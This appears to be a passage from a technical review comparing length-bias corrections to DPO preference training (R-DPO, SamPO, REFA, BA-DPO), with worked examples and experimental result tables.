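| Answer | DPO, β = 1 | LN-DPO, β = 55 | R-DPO, β = 1, α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short good | 0.366 | 0.265 | 0.446 |
| Long good | 0.366 | 0.443 | 0.285 |
| Short bad | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.164 |
| Long bad | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.105 |

R-DPO makes the short answer 1.57 times as likely as the long one at both levels of quality, whereas LN-DPO favours the longer of two good answers and the shorter of two bad ones. R-DPO introduces a bias toward short answers here because the labels in this example contain no length preference. If annotators had instead added 0.005 to their reward for every token, R-DPO would remove exactly that bonus and restore the probabilities in the DPO column. Its reward is easy to defend when annotators overvalue each token by a known, constant amount.

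Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries. On the dialogues with β = 0.1, DPO's win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, as its answers grew to almost twice the length of the fine-tuned model's. R-DPO's win rate kept improving over two epochs and finished above DPO's, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. GPT-4's usual bias toward longer answers cannot explain R-DPO's lead, even though GPT-4 was the judge.

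The trained models still did not behave like the ideal policy. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward on the models' own answers, and longer answers scored higher even after training with R-DPO.

### SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues proposed SamPO, which keeps DPO's sum of log-ratios but takes it over the same number of tokens in both answers. If the shorter answer has m tokens, SamPO uses all of them and draws m tokens at random from the longer one. The model still processes both answers in full, so sampling affects only which log-ratios enter the score.

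The expected sum of m randomly chosen log-ratios is m times their average. The expected difference in score is therefore

β · m · (average log-ratio of y⁺ − average log-ratio of y⁻), where m = min(|y⁺|, |y⁻|)

This is LN-DPO's difference with a separate β for each pair, so on average SamPO ranks the two answers in a pair as LN-DPO does. In the earlier example, the 200-token and 50-token answers had summed log-ratios of 4 and 2. SamPO's expected sums are 1 and 2, so the rejected answer ranks higher.

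SamPO corrects for length differences between the two answers in a pair but not between pairs, so pairs with long answers still dominate a batch, as they do in DPO.

The changing scale also means that, in general, no policy can satisfy every pair. Take β = 0.1 and three answers with 10, 100 and 100 tokens and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. To match the labels, the second answer's average log-ratio must exceed the first's by 1, and the third's must exceed the second's by 0.1. The third's would then exceed the first's by 1.1, but matching the labels for that pair requires a difference of 2. The optimum is a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, so r and the lengths alone do not determine its reward.

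Sampling also adds noise. Suppose the token log-ratios in a 400-token answer have a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum over a random sample of 100 tokens then has a standard deviation of about 4.3, or 0.43 in the margin at β = 0.1. Because −log σ is convex, this noise raises the expected loss and moves the minimum again.

Lu and colleagues chose sampling over averaging because averaging removes the variation among tokens. They tested both methods on Tulu-2-13B using UltraFeedback. They also ran R-DPO, which they call "Length-normed DPO" although it does not divide by length.

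| Measure | DPO | SamPO | Averaged version | R-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 15.0 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 10.7 | 11.8 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 372 | 339 | 283 | 250 |
| Mean accuracy on five other benchmarks (%) | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 52.6 |

SamPO's lead over the averaged version does not establish that sampling is better than averaging, because the two methods also differ in effective β. For a pair of responses with 400 and 100 tokens, the averaged version multiplies each response's per-token average by the mean length, 250, while SamPO's expected score multiplies it by 100. The averaged version's effective β is therefore 2.5 times as large, and all the runs used β = 0.1, which left this difference uncorrected.

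A second experiment is better evidence that the correction matters. Lu and colleagues trained the same model only on pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. DPO's mean accuracy on the five benchmarks fell to 40.6%, while SamPO's was 49.7%. On pairs with a longer preferred answer, the two methods scored about the same, 51.0% and 50.8%. The preferred answer was always shorter in one subset and always longer in the other, so DPO's formula alone does not explain the drop.

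SamPO's effect on length varied with the data. With Pythia 2.8B, its answers to the Anthropic dialogues averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Its Reddit summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens compared with 54. SimPO averaged only 15 tokens on the dialogues, and many of its answers left out necessary content.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also changes how the loss counts an answer's tokens, by reparameterizing the likelihood, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

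### REFA penalizes stopping early

The penalty that Gupta and colleagues add to counter the shortcut they infer from their URSLA conjecture is, for each answer in the dataset,

λ · P(end marker after |y| − 1 tokens) · max(0, T − |y|)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and T is a target length, which in the experiments is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt. If that answer has 400 tokens, it adds nothing to the loss, while a 100-token answer whose end marker has probability 0.9 adds 270λ. Reducing that probability to 0.5 lowers the penalty to 150λ.

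REFA's penalty does not keep the original objective. The loss has no reference policy, and the penalty depends on the policy's own stopping probabilities at fixed points in the dataset. The penalty still pushes those probabilities down at the policy that best fits the preferences, so the optimum of the combined loss no longer matches the labels. How far the optimum moves depends on λ and on which answers are in the data. The penalty that Im and colleagues put on a pair's likelihood can also move the optimum, for a similar reason.

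A KL-regularized objective can also discourage short answers. Park and colleagues point out that their derivation works for penalties other than α|y|. To discourage answers shorter than T, a developer could use the reward r(x,y) − α · max(0, T − |y|), which leads to a DPO loss with the extra margin α · max(0, T − |y⁺|) − α · max(0, T − |y⁻|). This reward penalizes short answers that the policy writes, whereas REFA's penalty applies to end markers in stored answers.

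Gupta and colleagues report that their full method gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct a raw win rate of 60.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2. The full method also has other features, such as training on sets of answers, so these figures do not measure the penalty's effect.

### BA-DPO learns the size of the bias

BA-DPO (Bias-Adjusted DPO), by Ferrara and colleagues, learns how much annotators favour an attribute, instead of fixing the amount in advance. The user declares the attribute, such as being long, and δ is 1 for an answer that has it and 0 otherwise. Annotator k has a bias θₖ, and the loss is

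−log σ( u + θₖ · (δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻)) )

where u is DPO's difference in implicit reward. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together. A simpler "pooled" version uses one θ for all annotators. After training, the developer discards the biases and keeps the policy.

The bias term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. With θ = 0.8 and u = 0, the weight w is 0.31 when the longer answer won and 0.69 when the shorter one won, and it stays at 0.5 when the two are similar in length. R-DPO's length term works the same way, with α as a fixed bias and the token count as the attribute.

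BA-DPO also keeps the KL-regularized objective. The bias is added to the reward and does not enter Z(x), so the ideal policy is optimal for the reward that remains after subtracting the bias. But the labels cannot determine how much of a shared preference to subtract, so the amount depends on the training procedure. The policy starts as the reference policy and the biases start at zero. Because the biases have a much higher learning rate, they absorb most of the shared preference before the policy does.

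BA-DPO's experiments show how much its bias estimate depends on the optimizer. One version gives each annotator a separate bias, and another writes each bias as a shared mean plus an individual deviation. Both can represent the same biases, but the shared mean is learned faster. On real annotations, the first version removed 17% of the length that DPO had added, and the second removed about half. The starting value made less difference. The pooled bias settled at 0.84 when it started at 0.99, and at 0.77 to 0.81 when it started at zero. The estimate is therefore fairly stable across starting values, but the data alone do not determine it.

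### The comparison on MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues compared BA-DPO with R-DPO and SamPO on MultiPref, a public dataset that identifies its annotators. They ran all the methods themselves. Four of 227 annotators judged each of 10,461 pairs, and removing ties left 30,847 judgments. In 59% of these judgments, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer answer won 73% of the time.

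The experiments updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct but trained only small added weight matrices (LoRA) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β = 0.1 and three random seeds. Each model answered 300 held-out prompts, with a limit of 512 new tokens per answer. "Removed" is the percentage of DPO's length increase over the reference policy that a method eliminated.

The "gap" measures whether the policy has learned the annotators' preference for length. It is the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs with a long answer minus its accuracy on pairs whose answers are similar in length, in percentage points.

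| Method | 0.5B, tokens | 0.5B, removed (%) | 0.5B, gap | 8B, tokens | 8B, removed (%) | 8B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | – | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0 | 12.6 | 378 | 0 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 45 | 1.9 | 344 | 50 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, mean and deviations | 335 | 51 | 0.1 | 347 | 46 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 77 | −4.0 | 317 | 89 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38 | 8.8 | 383 | −7 | 6.1 |

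R-DPO reduced length the most, but its gap became negative. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the policy now prefers the shorter answer on the affected pairs. A separate 0.5B run also shows a modest reversal, with an accuracy of 46.9% on those pairs. The longer answer won 73% of the votes, so if the policy's choices were otherwise unrelated to the votes, it would favour the shorter answer in about 57% of pairs.

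The difference between R-DPO's and BA-DPO's results may also come from the choice of α. For two answers that differ by 200 tokens, α = 0.005 adds 1.0 to the margin, which is enough to explain a 73% preference for the longer answer without any difference in quality. R-DPO's correction grows with the length difference, whereas BA-DPO gives every long answer the same correction. With α = 0.02, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as the published value, the term would be 4.0 and imply a 98% preference. At that setting, the 0.5B model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens. A value below 0.005 might have given R-DPO a result close to BA-DPO's, but Ferrara and colleagues report only these two settings.

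SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, but the difference was clear only with the smaller model. With the 8B model, the 95% interval for the length removed was −7% ± 9%, which includes zero. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that SamPO gave shorter answers in three of their four comparisons. The smaller SamPO model also moved further from the reference policy than the DPO model did (a KL divergence of 0.044 per token, compared with 0.033), so a weaker effective KL penalty may have contributed to its longer answers.

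If longer answers are sometimes better, pairs with a large difference in length could also differ more in quality, and a good policy might predict them more accurately. A gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that a policy treats length correctly. The judge model's scores don't resolve the question, because on the 8B model they rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference policy to 5.7 for R-DPO, 6.1 for BA-DPO, 6.5 for DPO and 6.7 for SamPO.

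### What the user has to know in advance

Each method relies on a judgment about length that preference labels do not supply.

| Method | What the user sets | What the user has to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | α | How much annotators overvalue each extra token |
| SamPO | Only β | That the average log-ratio per token is the right basis for comparison |
| REFA | Target length T and strength λ | How long an answer should be |
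| BA-DPO | The definition of "long" and the biases' learning rate | That the reference policy's treatment of length is acceptable |

R-DPO's α does not transfer easily between datasets. When Park and colleagues compared length with win rate, they used values of 0.005 and 0.01 for the Anthropic dialogues and 0.2 and 0.5 for the much shorter Reddit summaries. However, they also trained one dialogue model with 0.1. BA-DPO does not require this number, but it preserves the reference policy's tendencies, including any wordiness. For some attributes, the user can set a target instead, such as signing half of all letters with a woman's name. Ferrara and colleagues see no comparable target for length.

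They suggest that a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased could determine the shared level of bias. For length, selecting those annotators would require knowing how much a longer answer is worth.
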